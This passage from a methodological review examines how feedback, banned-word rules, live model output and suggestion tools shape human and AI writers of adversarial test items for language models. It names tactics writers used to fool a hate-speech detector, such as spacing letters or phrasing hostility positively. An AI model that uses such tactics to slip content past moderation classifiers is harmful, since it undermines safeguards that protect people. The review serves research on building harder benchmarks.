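Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier research to support the idea that expert feedback and self-assessment improve annotators' work. In one of these studies, *Shepherding the crowd yields better work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012), crowdworkers wrote reviews of products they owned. One group received no immediate feedback, one assessed its own reviews, and one received an expert's assessment. Both kinds of assessment led to better reviews than no immediate feedback, and the workers who received an expert's assessment also revised more.

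This study is more direct evidence for feedback than the trial by Nangia and colleagues, which combined feedback with the removal of weaker writers. It is less relevant to test items, though, because a product review has no reference answer that could be wrong and no model to defeat. It therefore can't show whether feedback makes items more valid or harder for models. Its result for self-assessment may not apply to test items either, since asking writers to explain their questions had no reliable effect on difficulty in the Nangia trial. Grading one's own work may demand more thought than adding a sentence of explanation, or the workers in the product-review study may have taken the request more seriously.

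There is little controlled evidence on how the feedback channel affects the items. But in a later experiment by Nangia and colleagues' research group, giving writers a chatroom with linguists had no measurable effect on them.

### Automated feedback and AI item writers

Models can now comment on a draft within seconds, which would remove the delay of human review. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested how good such comments are. They damaged copies of 326 short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story back and forth between English and German. They then asked eight models for feedback and told them to call a text perfect if they found no problem.

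When the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, called a story perfect, it was right 52% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, because only a quarter of the stories were undamaged. Human raters found most models' comments specific and mostly correct, but the models often missed a story's biggest problem. Current models are much stronger and may do better. A reviewer of test items who comments usefully on the wording but misses a wrong reference answer would have the same weakness as the five-minute review.

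*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system in which AI agents, rather than people, turn existing datasets into new test items. The system has two kinds of feedback. Within a batch, a reviewing agent comments on each draft, a second agent revises it once, and a final reviewer accepts or rejects it. Between batches, a model takes the finished test and another agent studies the model's mistakes.

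The second process resembles a feedback round for human writers. The agent checks the reference answer for each question that the model got wrong, and ignores questions whose answers it can't confirm. It compares the remaining mistakes with similar questions that the model answered correctly, then writes advice that identifies the misleading cue and the detail that should have settled the answer. The writing agent uses this advice to make a new batch of questions without seeing the old ones.

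Xiong and colleagues removed one component at a time on three benchmarks. Without the round of feedback from a model's mistakes, the final reviewer accepted fewer items:

| Benchmark | Accepted with the feedback round | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about artworks | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Judging whether a recording answers a question | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| Resisting misleading descriptions of a photograph | 71.0% | 61.0% |
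| Average | 76.7% | 67.7% |

To obtain 200 accepted items, the system would need about 261 candidates with the feedback and 295 without it. The improvement is consistent across the three benchmarks. The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each is based on 200 candidates. If so, each difference is only about two standard errors. The three differences together are unlikely to be due to chance, although a second run of the whole system might give somewhat different rates.

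Two AI judges scored the accepted items almost equally with and without feedback, both for answer validity and for how well they tested the intended skill. Feedback therefore seems to have reduced waste without raising the quality of the final set. The comparison has no figures for how many items models got wrong, although the advice was meant to make items harder. The final reviewer also ran on the same model as the writing agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the two may have missed the same flaws.

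Both versions included item-by-item revision, so this comparison doesn't test its effect. A closer test comes from Xiong and colleagues, who replaced the entire writing process, including the draft review and repair, with a single agent that wrote and checked its own items. The acceptance rate fell to 18.8% on average. But that agent also lacked the separate stages for proposing ideas and designing the item, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of any one stage.

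None of this is direct evidence about human writers. An AI agent doesn't get bored, respond to a bonus or leave after a discouraging comment, and it can follow written advice on every item in a batch. Some of these differences make the experiment easier to interpret. The same model writes with and without feedback, so the result can't be due to practice or to weak writers leaving, either of which could explain the result of the trial by Nangia and colleagues. The experiment does give organisers a type of message to try with people. The feedback messages in that trial reported scores without explaining them, whereas BenchHarness describes the cue that misled the model and the detail it overlooked.

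## Updating the writing rules each round to block model shortcuts

Reviewers who comment on single items, or on one writer's batch, rarely catch a habit that many writers share. A reviewer who sees "never" in one statement has no reason to object to it. The problem is visible only in the whole collection, if most statements containing "never" have the same label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found many such habits in SNLI, as they report in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To create this dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A simple classifier that saw only the writer's sentence picked the right label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Writers often made a true sentence by replacing a detail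 with something vaguer, a possible one by adding a purpose, and a false one by adding a negation. They may have learned some of this from the guidelines, which included an example that turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". If so, better guidelines might remove those habits.

Organisers can do this while the writing is still going on:

1. Writers produce a batch of items.
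2. The organisers train a model on everything collected so far, and another on the writers' sentences without the texts they refer to.
3. They look for the shortcuts these models could be using.
4. They turn the shortcuts into compulsory rules or optional paid challenges for the next batch, and repeat.

Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, used a similar loop to get more varied wording from crowdworkers. A classifier picked out the most influential words in earlier paraphrases, and crowdworkers could not use those words in later ones. The writers never work against a model, so this isn't a model round.

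### How a word gets banned

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ].

Suppose writers have produced 3,000 statements, 1,000 for each of three labels. "Never" appears in 120 of them, and 96 of those are labeled "definitely incorrect". Then *p*(word, label) is 96/3,000, or 0.032, *p*(word) is 0.04 and *p*(label) is 0.333. Dividing the first by the product of the other two gives 2.4, and the natural logarithm of that is the PMI, 0.88. A PMI of zero would mean no connection between the word and the label, and the maximum with three equally common labels is 1.10. A model that answers "definitely incorrect" whenever a statement contains "never" will be right on 80% of those statements without using the text they refer to.

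A rare word that appears only three times, always in incorrect statements, gets the maximum PMI, although this could easily be chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to each word's count for every label before calculating PMI. "Never" then has an adjusted count of 196 out of 420 in incorrect statements and a PMI of 0.34, while the rare word has 103 out of 303 and a PMI of 0.02. The organisers can then rank the words for each label and ban those with the highest PMI.

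Banning a word from one type of statement can create a new shortcut. Suppose that writers stop using "never" in incorrect statements for four more rounds but still use it 24 times a round in other statements. Over all five rounds, 96 of its 216 uses are in incorrect statements, and the unsmoothed PMI falls to 0.29. In the later rounds alone, however, no statement containing "never" is definitely incorrect, so a model can use the word to rule out that label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting items after collection can have the same effect, and suggest balancing a word across the labels instead of eliminating it.

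### Five weekly rounds with three groups of writers

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested the whole loop against a comparison group. Writers read a sentence or so from the magazine *Slate* and wrote one definitely correct statement, one maybe correct statement and one definitely incorrect statement.

The researchers divided 121 crowdworkers who had passed a pre-test into three groups. They matched the groups on pre-test quality and otherwise assigned people roughly at random, but put three who didn't want to use a chatroom in the groups without one. In the end, 37 people wrote for the baseline group, 30 for the linguist group and 32 for the chat group. The groups worked at the same time for five one-week rounds, and each group wrote about 3,500 items per round. In each round, four validators labelled each of 500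 items from every group, and the majority label, counting the writer's own, became the reference answer.

The first round was the same for everyone apart from the chatroom. After each round, five linguists examined the items and the models trained on them, then set the rules for the linguist and chat groups. They banned five to seven words each time. By the fifth round, writers could not use "there", "can", "may", "might", "some" or "people" in a definitely correct statement. The list for maybe correct statements had seven words, including "often" and "many", and the list for definitely incorrect ones had eight, including "never", "not" and "only". "Some" was banned from both definitely correct and maybe correct statements, so writers following the rules could use it only in definitely incorrect ones, which is the side effect described above.

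From the second round, each task also offered one optional challenge, assigned at random, with a bonus of 5 to 10 cents per statement:

| Challenge | Rounds | Attempted, linguist group | Attempted, chat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a word banned under another label | 2 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Use a synonym or antonym of a word in the text | 2, 3 | 39.5% | 24.5% |
| Reverse the order of two noun phrases | 2, 3 | 36.7% | 29.4% |
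| Include a relative clause | 2 | 35.0% | 24.3% |
| Refer to two points in time | 2 | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| Rely on background knowledge | 2, 4 | 32.9% | 15.9% |
| Reuse no content words from the text | 4, 5 | 29.2% | 22.3% |
| Change the level of formality | 5 | 25.3% | 15.0% |
| Mention a part of something in the text | 3 | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Use a more general or more specific word | 2, 3 | 22.8% | 23.7% |
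| Change the grammar, such as tense or number | 4 | 22.6% | 13.4% |
| Use only content words from the text | 4, 5 | 21.8% | 30.4% |

Overall, writers attempted 28.6% of the challenges in the linguist group and 21.2% in the chat group. Parrish and colleagues say that writers attempted the more abstract challenges, such as background knowledge, less often. That is true of the chat group, but the linguist group attempted background knowledge at an above-average rate. The linguist group's rates fit the timing of the challenges better than their abstractness. Each challenge offered only in the second round had a higher rate than any introduced later, perhaps because the novelty wore off. More than half of the writers in these two groups said they would have attempted more challenges for better pay.

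Only eight writers across all three groups lost their place for poor work, so losing weak writers explains much less here than it could in Nangia and colleagues' trial of expert grading. But the linguist group got the bans and the challenges together, so the results don't separate their effects.

### How much harder the items became

Models trained on a group's items and tested on its validated items scored about five points lower in the groups with rules than in the baseline group. That comparison mixes the difficulty of the test with the quality of the training data. Parrish and colleagues therefore also used a fixed model, a copy of RoBERTa trained only on MNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Parrish and colleagues' preprint gives its accuracy on all the validated items collected up to each point. The last row is calculated from the first and fifth:

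| Items included | Baseline | Linguist | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Rounds 1–2 | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| Rounds 1–3 | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Rounds 1–4 | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Rounds 1–5 | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Rounds 2–5 alone | 87.8% | 82.0% | 83.5% |

The published version shows these results as a chart and describes the same trend. The final gap between the baseline and linguist groups is five points, but two points of it already existed in the first round, before there were any rules. The chat group started two points above the baseline and finished three below it. The linguist group's items had the hardest final scores, but the chat group's items changed more relative to where each group began.

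For the four rounds with rules, accuracy was about 5.8 points below baseline in the linguist group and 4.3 in the chat group. Subtracting the first-round differences changes these figures to 3.8 and 6.3. This adjustment may not be warranted, since with 500 items per group a first-round difference of two points could easily be chance. With or without it, the rules seem to have lowered accuracy by roughly four to six points. This estimate is less certain than one would expect from the number of items, because so few people wrote them.

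The baseline items became easier over time, while the linguist group's score stayed steady, apparently because of the rules. Baseline writers may have settled into routines, which would fit the rise in their group's average PMI between words and labels from round to round. After the first round, the researchers also dropped very short texts because writers found them confusing, and this could have made the items easier in all three groups. If so, the linguist group's items must have become harder in other ways to keep its score steady.

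The choice of fixed model also matters. MNLI contains the same giveaway words that the linguists were banning, so a model trained on it has learned to rely on them. Its lower accuracy may show only that these shortcuts no longer worked, as the linguists intended, and not that the items required better reasoning. A model that had never learned the shortcuts might be equally accurate on both sets.

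The validation rate was slightly lower in the linguist group (89.8%) and the chat group (91.4%) than in the baseline group (93.7%). Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was also lower, at 0.655 in the linguist group and 0.640 in the chat group, compared with 0.709 in the baseline group. Parrish and colleagues attribute this to harder items, and think faulty labels are unlikely to explain the models' lower scores because they tested the models only on validated items. That is plausible, but a majority of five can still agree on a debatable label. Parrish and colleagues also did not have a separate set of people answer the items, so the gap between human and model scores is unknown.

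### What happened to the shortcuts

The researchers also trained a model on the statements without the texts. Its accuracy rose with more training data in every group, but less in the two groups with rules. The difference between the groups' trends was only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.049). The same test on a model already trained on MNLI gave a much clearer result (*p* < 0.001). All the statement-only models stayed above chance, so the rules reduced the artefacts but did not remove them.

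Average PMI fell steadily in both groups with rules. However, the linguists chose the banned words by their PMI, so the average should fall if writers obey the rules, even if a model still has other shortcuts to use. In a more independent check, a model's only input was the share of a statement's words that also appeared in the text. It beat a blind guess by 9.5 points on the baseline items, 8.1 on the linguist group's and 6.9 on the chat group's.

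HANS is a set of trick items in which a statement reuses words from the text without following from it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer thanked the judge. Models already trained on MNLI did better on two of the three types of trick if they were then trained on items from the groups with rules. The published *p*-values are 0.015 and 0.012 after correction for seven comparisons, while the preprint gave uncorrected values about seven times smaller. On the third type, the preprint reports that the groups with rules did worse than baseline, but the published version describes the results as too noisy to interpret. The linguists had also consulted HANS between rounds, and two of their challenges dealt directly with word overlap. The gains therefore show that the linguists could fix a problem they were looking for.

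Training on the new items brought no clear benefit on other test sets. Models trained on the three groups' items did about equally well on other genres of MNLI and on Adversarial NLI. This result matters mainly to people collecting training data.

### The chatroom and the cost

Writers in the chat group could talk to the linguists on Slack. Most of their questions were about whether a particular strategy counted as meeting a challenge. Writers earned $1.50 for participating at all and $10 for participating actively. From the third round, the linguists also posted creative examples from earlier work. The number of active writers still fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth.

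The chatroom had no measurable effect on the items. It may have made writers more careful, since the chat group's attempts at challenges succeeded more often than the linguist group's in the last two rounds. Supervising the baseline group took about one hour a week. The linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week on analysis and rules, and the chatroom added another 8 to 10. With expert time at $40 an hour, an item cost about $0.38 in the baseline group, $0.50 in the linguist group and $0.60 in the chat group. Writers enjoyed the work almost equally with and without the chatroom. Everyone already had the rules in writing, so the null result is weak evidence about the effect of personal contact where the instructions are poor.

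Most of the linguist group's extra cost came from analysis, which takes about as long for a large batch as for a small one. With ten times as many items per round and the same expert hours, the extra cost over the baseline would fall from 31% to about 7%.

### One-off rules in a Chinese dataset

Setting the rules once is cheaper still, but the project then can't respond to what writers do. *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) collected 56,000 Chinese items of the same type from 145 university students, under four sets of instructions. The first asked for one statement per label, and the second asked for three, in the hope that writers would run out of easy ideas. The second set led to more negations in false statements, which the last two sets tried to remedy. The third offered a bonus for variety and for false statements without a negation. The fourth allowed a negation in only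 one of the three false statements and paid writers less if they broke this rule.

The accuracy figures are for models trained on a translation of MNLI. The last column gives the word that best predicted a false statement and the share of its uses that were in false statements:

| Instructions | BERT | RoBERTa | Items with unanimous labels | Best clue to a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One statement per label | 77.3% | 78.9% | 62.1% | "any" (97%) |
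| Three per label | 73.6% | 77.3% | 63.5% | "any" (94%) |
| Three, with a bonus | 68.6% | 71.3% | 57.2% | "any" (93%) |
| Three, with a limit on negations | 65.8% | 70.8% | 57.6% | "only" (83%) |

Both remedies made the items five to eight points harder for the models than a plain request for three statements did, though people also agreed less often. For RoBERTa, the bonus accounts for nearly all of the drop. Hu and colleagues don't describe random assignment, and they devised the last two sets of instructions after seeing the results of the second, so experience could have made the later items harder.

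When writers had to limit their negations, they turned to "only", which was a slightly weaker clue but still a good one. In the test set, which came entirely from the last two conditions, a model could still label 65% of the items correctly from the statement alone, compared with 38% for always guessing the same label. Parrish and colleagues also had "only" on their fifth-round ban list. These substitutions are the best argument for repeating the analysis every round, because organisers can deal with a substitute once it becomes common.

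One kind of shortcut can also replace another. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, found weaker links between words and labels in items collected by two alternative methods, but suspected that this was only because the statements repeated so much of the text, which is itself a known artefact.

A live display could give writers feedback within a few seconds. In *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation*, Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) showed writers red, yellow or green signals for seven kinds of artefact, with explanations, before they submitted an item. In a study with 23 writers, artefacts fell by an average of 46% across the versions of the system, and models did worse on the items. But the researchers measured artefacts with the same scores that the writers were trying to improve, and each version produced only 69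 items. They also don't report how well people answered the items, so models may have done worse partly because some items were bad.

### Pivots for fooling a hate-speech detector

Researchers can give writers ideas to try as well as words to avoid. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained writers wrote about 40,000 short texts, some hateful and some harmless, over four rounds against a detector that the researchers retrained each time. In the second round only, the researchers gave the writers 22 "pivots", which were types of statement taken from earlier research on detectors' mistakes.

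Ten pivots were for hateful texts. They included rhetorical questions, spaces between the letters of a word, and hostility phrased in positive terms such as "love". The other twelve were for harmless texts that might look hateful, such as a complaint about a black cat, harsh criticism of an institution, or a reply that quotes abuse to reject it.

Writers fooled the detector with 54.7% of their texts in the first round and 34.3% in the second, when they had the pivots. The rate then settled at about 28%. The detector in the second round had already trained on the first round's texts, so the drop doesn't show that the pivots failed. Half of the second-round texts were also small edits of existing ones, which writers made without seeing the detector's response. No comparison group wrote without pivots, and the published error rates are broken down by type of hate, not by pivot, so nobody can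 tell which of the 22 pivots worked.

The side effects are better documented. Some writers produced unrealistic texts to fit the pivot they had been assigned. Several also filled in templates, changing only the name of the targeted group, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found. For the third round, Vidgen and colleagues banned templates and put more stress on realism, and writers took inspiration from real hateful posts. Agreement among validators fell from an alpha of 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, when more of the hateful texts were subtle.

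The pivots also make the project's main evidence of success harder to interpret. The detector's accuracy on HateCheck, an outside set of tests, rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that HateCheck tests many of the weaknesses that the pivots exploit. They found only 21 texts in their dataset that matched HateCheck items apart from capitals and punctuation. The shared weaknesses are a bigger concern than the shared sentences, as they were when the linguists consulted HANS.

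### Whether a ban tells writers anything about models

A list of banned words contains very little information about models. Organisers can calculate PMI from what writers wrote, without running a model. Someone who reads that "never" is off limits doesn't learn that a model could use it to guess the label, or that a person would read the text first. The list changes the items only because writers obey it. Most of the optional challenges similarly describe a feature of language, such as a relative clause, without explaining why it might matter.

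Vidgen and colleagues' pivots go further, because most of them name something that detectors are known to get wrong. The entry on misspelling even gives writers guidance about a difference between humans and models, though a narrow one. People still understand a misspelled word, but the model misclassifies it. A general account of how models answer would also cover cases that nobody had thought to list.

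The students who replaced negations with "only" followed the rule but still gave the label away. If they had known that any word used mainly with one label helps a model guess, they might have avoided "only" too, or they might have ignored the explanation and followed the rule as before. Parrish and colleagues' design could test this by adding a group that gets the same banned words and the reason for banning them.

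## Showing writers the model's answers while they write

Writers who can see a model's answers as they type get evidence within seconds, though only about that model. A list of banned words can't provide such evidence.

### What the screen shows

Besides the model's current answer, many live interfaces highlight the words that most influenced it. For a system based on text search, Wallace and colleagues highlighted the words that matched stored text. For a neural network, they estimated how far the network's score for its answer would fall without each word. If *f* is that score and *v*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word *i* inside the network, the estimate is

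importance of word *i* = (∂*f*/∂*v*ᵢ) · *v*ᵢ.

The derivative measures how much small changes in those numbers affect the score. Multiplying it by the numbers themselves approximates the effect of setting them all to zero, which is close to deleting the word. The calculation is fast enough to repeat as the writer types, but it measures one word at a time and can miss redundant clues. In a question about the American politician Huey Long, a writer followed the highlighting and replaced the name Charles Coughlin with "a Catholic priest and radio show host". The network still answered correctly, presumably from the remaining clues.

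An interface can also show the evidence behind an answer. In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), players wrote true or false claims based on a Wikipedia page. The screen showed which sentences a search system would pick out as evidence and which words had led it to them, so players could reword the claim to avoid those words. A writer earned points only when another player judged the claim correctly but needed time or evidence to do so, which gave writers little reason to be vague. However, players wrote to challenge other people. Eisenschlos and colleagues expected claims that were difficult for players to be difficult for computers too, but later models did better than people on the resulting dataset, FM2.

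### One edit to a quiz question

In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the answer is "conic section". The draft describes shapes made by passing a plane through a "namesake solid" and lists the hyperbola, ellipse and parabola among them. The search system answers correctly, and the screen highlights "hyperbola", "plane", "ellipse" and "parabola".

The writer replaces the phrase that mentions the ellipse and the parabola with a description of the solid as one whose area is one-third π*r*² times its height. The system now answers "sphere". A person who knows what a hyperbola is can still work out the answer, so this looks like a true success.

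But the new clue is wrong, because the formula gives the volume of a cone, not its area. The edit that removed the giveaway also introduced this mistake. The screen showed only that the model had changed its answer, so an editor or a validator would have to catch the mistake.

### Two rounds of quiz questions

In Wallace and colleagues' first round, writers tried to defeat the search system. In the second, they could choose between the search system and a neural network, both trained on a larger collection of about 110,000 questions. Of the 1,213 questions, 807 targeted the search system and 406 the neural network. Writers who gave up on defeating the model could still submit the question.

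People found the adversarial questions no harder than ordinary championship questions, and answered them with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones. Models did much worse on the adversarial questions. A second neural network, which no writer had seen, answered 54.1% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4% of the first-round adversarial questions.

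Live matches gave a similar result. In 2017, a system built by the company Studio Ousia beat a team of expert players 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of comparable strength on forty questions written against the search system. At a larger event, seven human teams played several models on more than 400 questions written against the neural network, and the humans won every match.

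Questions written against the search system also defeated the neural networks, but questions written against the network had little effect on the search system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the difference has to do with names. On average, 46% of the names in an ordinary question had appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 35% for questions aimed at the search system and 44% for those aimed at the network. Writers facing the search system had to remove familiar names, which all the models relied on. Those facing the network could often succeed by rephrasing, which has less effect on a system that looks for specific words.

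No comparison group wrote without the display, so it is unclear how much these skilled writers gained from it. Several said in interviews that it was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which quizzes use again and again. One writer had used Kraków becoming a free city as a clue to the Congress of Vienna, without realising how common that clue was, and the model recognised it immediately. The writer learned about past quizzes as well as about the model, and the lesson about quizzes probably stays useful when the model changes.

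### A competition with newer models

Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber built a fuller display for a writing competition in spring 2023. The writer chose a Wikipedia page, whose title became the answer, and several systems responded to the question as it took shape:

- Two retrievers looked for relevant passages. One matched words, giving more weight to rare ones. The other, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), used a neural network to match passages by meaning.
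- DistilBERT, a small language model, extracted an answer from retrieved text.
- T5, a larger language model, answered from memory.
- Highlighting showed which word would be most likely to change the prediction if the writer replaced it.

When a system's answer didn't match the intended one, the screen displayed "Fooled This Machine". Sung and colleagues left ChatGPT out of this live display because it responded too slowly, but writers could check a leaderboard afterwards to see whether their questions had fooled it.

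Twelve teams wrote questions over two competition rounds, and eight human teams and four machine teams tried to answer them. The writers produced 399 questions, of which 184 were used after editing. Sung and colleagues don't compare the writers' work before and after feedback.

Sung and colleagues then estimated each question's difficulty for people and for machines separately, and sorted the questions into four groups:

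| Group | Share of the 184 questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated only machines | 39% | Which islands did a German admiral sailing for Russia name after an English captain? (shortened) |
| Defeated both | 36% | What colour did Real Madrid wear in the 2017 Champions League final? |
| Defeated only people | 13% | Which early Adidas Yeezy shoe had a name with a space theme? |
| Easy for both | 11% | Which famous artwork in France is also called La Gioconda? |

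About 72 questions, or 18% of those the teams wrote, therefore worked as adversarial questions should. Some of the questions that both groups got wrong were sound. The one about Real Madrid, for example, has a clear answer (purple) that few people remember.

The prize formula may not have helped. As published, it rewarded writers for a large difference between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, so a question that only people failed could earn as much as one that only machines failed.

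### Trivia writers and students

The quality of the competition's questions also depended heavily on who wrote them. About 57% of the questions from trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% from college students, although both groups could use the same display. One rejected question asked for a film about "one of the *most popular* and *well-known* icons in video games". A model may well get such a question wrong, but the writer can't learn from the display that "most popular" is a matter of opinion.

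Sung and colleagues link the difference to the trivia writers' knowledge of their community's norms, such as asking for one specific answer and avoiding subjective clues. But nobody was randomly assigned to learn those norms. The trivia writers also had more practice, probably knew more facts to build questions from, and had chosen question writing as a hobby. Any of these could lead to better questions without any guidance. The standard for an acceptable question also came from the trivia community, so its members knew in advance what the editors would want. With only twelve teams, one or two careless teams could noticeably lower a group's average.

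The published accounts also differ on who the writers were. In the later paper that introduced AdvScore, Sung and colleagues say that five members of the trivia community wrote the 399 questions and that the final set, AdvQA, has 182. If only trivia writers produced the 399, the students' questions can't be among them. The paper also reports that the organisers recruited experts because crowdworkers had often written ambiguous or badly formed questions in preliminary work. This supports choosing skilled writers, but it doesn't show that teaching the norms to unskilled ones would work.

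### Did the questions transfer to ChatGPT?

The writing screen didn't include ChatGPT, so its failures might show that the retrievers had guided writers towards weaknesses that other models share. Sung and colleagues draw this conclusion from the finding that 65% of the questions defeated both DPR and ChatGPT:

| | DPR correct | DPR incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT correct | 2% | 32% | 34% |
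| ChatGPT incorrect | 1% | 65% | 66% |
| Total | 3% | 97% | 100% |

DPR failed on 97% of the questions and ChatGPT on 66%. If the two failed independently, they would both fail on 0.97 × 0.66 = 64%. They actually both failed on 65%, so the overlap is no evidence of transfer. DPR failed so often that it had to fail on nearly every question ChatGPT failed on. Its failures weren't very informative either, since it could search only the 1,000 most popular Wikipedia pages.

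This doesn't prove that transfer was absent. Only 3% of the questions are in the "DPR correct" column, so a connection would be hard to see in the table even if there was one. But Sung and colleagues acknowledge that writers also used ChatGPT on their own, so some of its failures may come from questions that writers had already tried on it.

The figures for ChatGPT are also inconsistent. The text gives its accuracy as 40%, but the table implies 34%. If 40% were right, ChatGPT would have failed on only 60% of the questions, so the share that defeated both systems could not be 65%. By another count, 163 of the 184 questions defeated all four machine teams, including ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could have answered at most 21 (11%) correctly. The results may come from different sets of questions or different runs, but they can't all describe the same answers to the same 184 questions.

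Sung and colleagues also tested the retrieved evidence by showing it to ChatGPT. A question scored 0 if ChatGPT rated the evidence unhelpful and answered incorrectly, 1 if it rated the evidence helpful and answered correctly, and 2 if it rated the evidence helpful but answered incorrectly. DPR's evidence averaged 0.32 and the word-matching retriever's 0.22. Sung and colleagues interpret this as DPR being 10% more helpful to writers, but the score depends on ChatGPT's rating of the evidence and doesn't measure whether any writer used the evidence.

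Comparing drafts of the same question would be a better test of transfer. *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) did something close to this with multiple-choice questions about customs in different cultures. Writers saw which option GPT-3.5 chose and how confident it was, then revised the question as often as they liked. Among writers with no other assistance, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 48.91% to 37.5% by the tenth revision. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model whose answers the writers never saw, fell from 60.87% to 50%. The revisions therefore seem to have made the questions harder for both models by about the same amount.

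The figures for the tenth revision must come from a different number of questions than the two starting figures. The starting figures fit a set of 92 questions (45 and 56 correct), but 37.5% of 92 isn't a whole number. The later set is probably smaller, because few writers would revise a question ten times, so some of the fall may reflect which questions got that far. Chiu and colleagues also don't report how well other people answered the questions, so some revisions may have made them less clear instead of more demanding.

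### Assistants that propose questions

An interface can also suggest questions for the writer to submit. *Models in the Loop*, the study in which writers earned bonuses only for validated successes, tested this with random assignment. For each passage, writers marked an answer and could then ask an assistant, a model trained on existing questions, to propose a question, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some conditions the assistant also proposed the answer.

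*Models in the Loop* compared twenty conditions and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Eight of them show the main effects. The assistant offered either its likeliest questions or the ones that the target model had answered worst:

| Writers saw the target's answers | Assistant's suggestions | Median seconds per question | Validated error rate | Minutes per validated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
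| No | None | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| No | Likeliest questions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 |
| No | Questions the target answered worst | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
| Yes | None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Yes | Likeliest questions | 54.2 | 3.09% | 41 |
| Yes | Questions the target answered worst | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 |
| Yes | Likeliest questions, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 |
| Yes | Questions the target answered worst, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

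For writers working without an assistant, seeing the model's answers live and being offered a bonus for defeating it raised the validated error rate from 0.63% to 1.86%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the live answers from that of the bonus.

Suggested questions helped writers collect model errors more than live feedback did. Writers who received questions that the target had answered badly, but never saw its answers, had more than twice the validated error rate of writers who saw its answers and got no suggestions. The suggestions still depended on the target model, but the writers didn't have to work out its weaknesses for themselves.

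Assistants didn't always save time. The fastest condition with live answers cut the median time by 37%, from 61.5 to 38.5 seconds. But when the assistant suggested the questions the target model was least certain about, without proposing answers, the median rose to 72.1 seconds, probably because writers had to fix more of the suggested questions. On average, writers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question.

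Choosing suggestions by the target's failures also favours faulty suggestions, for the same reason that a strict model filter does. The published error rates count only questions that validators accepted, which removes much of this problem, but the validators agreed only moderately, and no separate test measured how accurately people answered the finished questions. The condition with the highest error rate, 9.46%, didn't produce the best training data. On a test of questions that BERT had once answered wrongly, a model trained on questions from that condition scored 36.2, while one trained on questions from the 5.63% condition scored 40.3.

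Chiu and colleagues randomly assigned 45 writers, mostly computer science students, to see only GPT-3.5's answer and confidence or to get help from a language model as well. The help included turning a one-sentence idea into a multiple-choice question and giving hints for revising it. Writers with help made about seven more revisions and spent about two and a half minutes longer, although the difference in time could be due to chance. They also each wrote 15.7% more hard questions, meaning questions that hardly any of nine models answered correctly.

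Averaged over those models, accuracy was 51.4% on the assisted questions and 54.3% on the others. Six of the nine did worse on the assisted questions, but the two strongest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, did about one percentage point better on them. GPT-4 had written the hints, so they may have led writers towards things that it and similarly strong models could already get right.

### What writers learn from one model

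The strongest evidence that live output helps is still the randomised comparison by Sugawara and colleagues, in which live output more than doubled the human–model gap on eight models that writers had never targeted. The comparison doesn't show how much of this substantial transfer comes from general lessons writers could reuse.

Two teams in a 2022 competition described what they learned from the same reading-comprehension model. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, first listed strategies from linguistics and tried them in a pilot. They also asked nonsensical questions. Given a passage about the Texas coloniser Stephen Austin, the model answered that he had won a Golden Globe in 1997. They concluded from these tests that the model looked for text similar to the question and returned something of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question.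 They then wrote questions that led it to the wrong person or place. Before validation, 62% of their 100 official questions had defeated the model.

In the experience of the other team, Romero Diaz and colleagues, the model was good at picking the right name even when the passage contained several others. Kovatchev and colleagues had found such competing names to be one of their most successful tactics. Both teams saw the model's answers to their own questions, but neither saw enough of them to settle which was right. Even within the Romero Diaz team, the three members' ratings of how likely each question was to defeat the model correlated only weakly to moderately.

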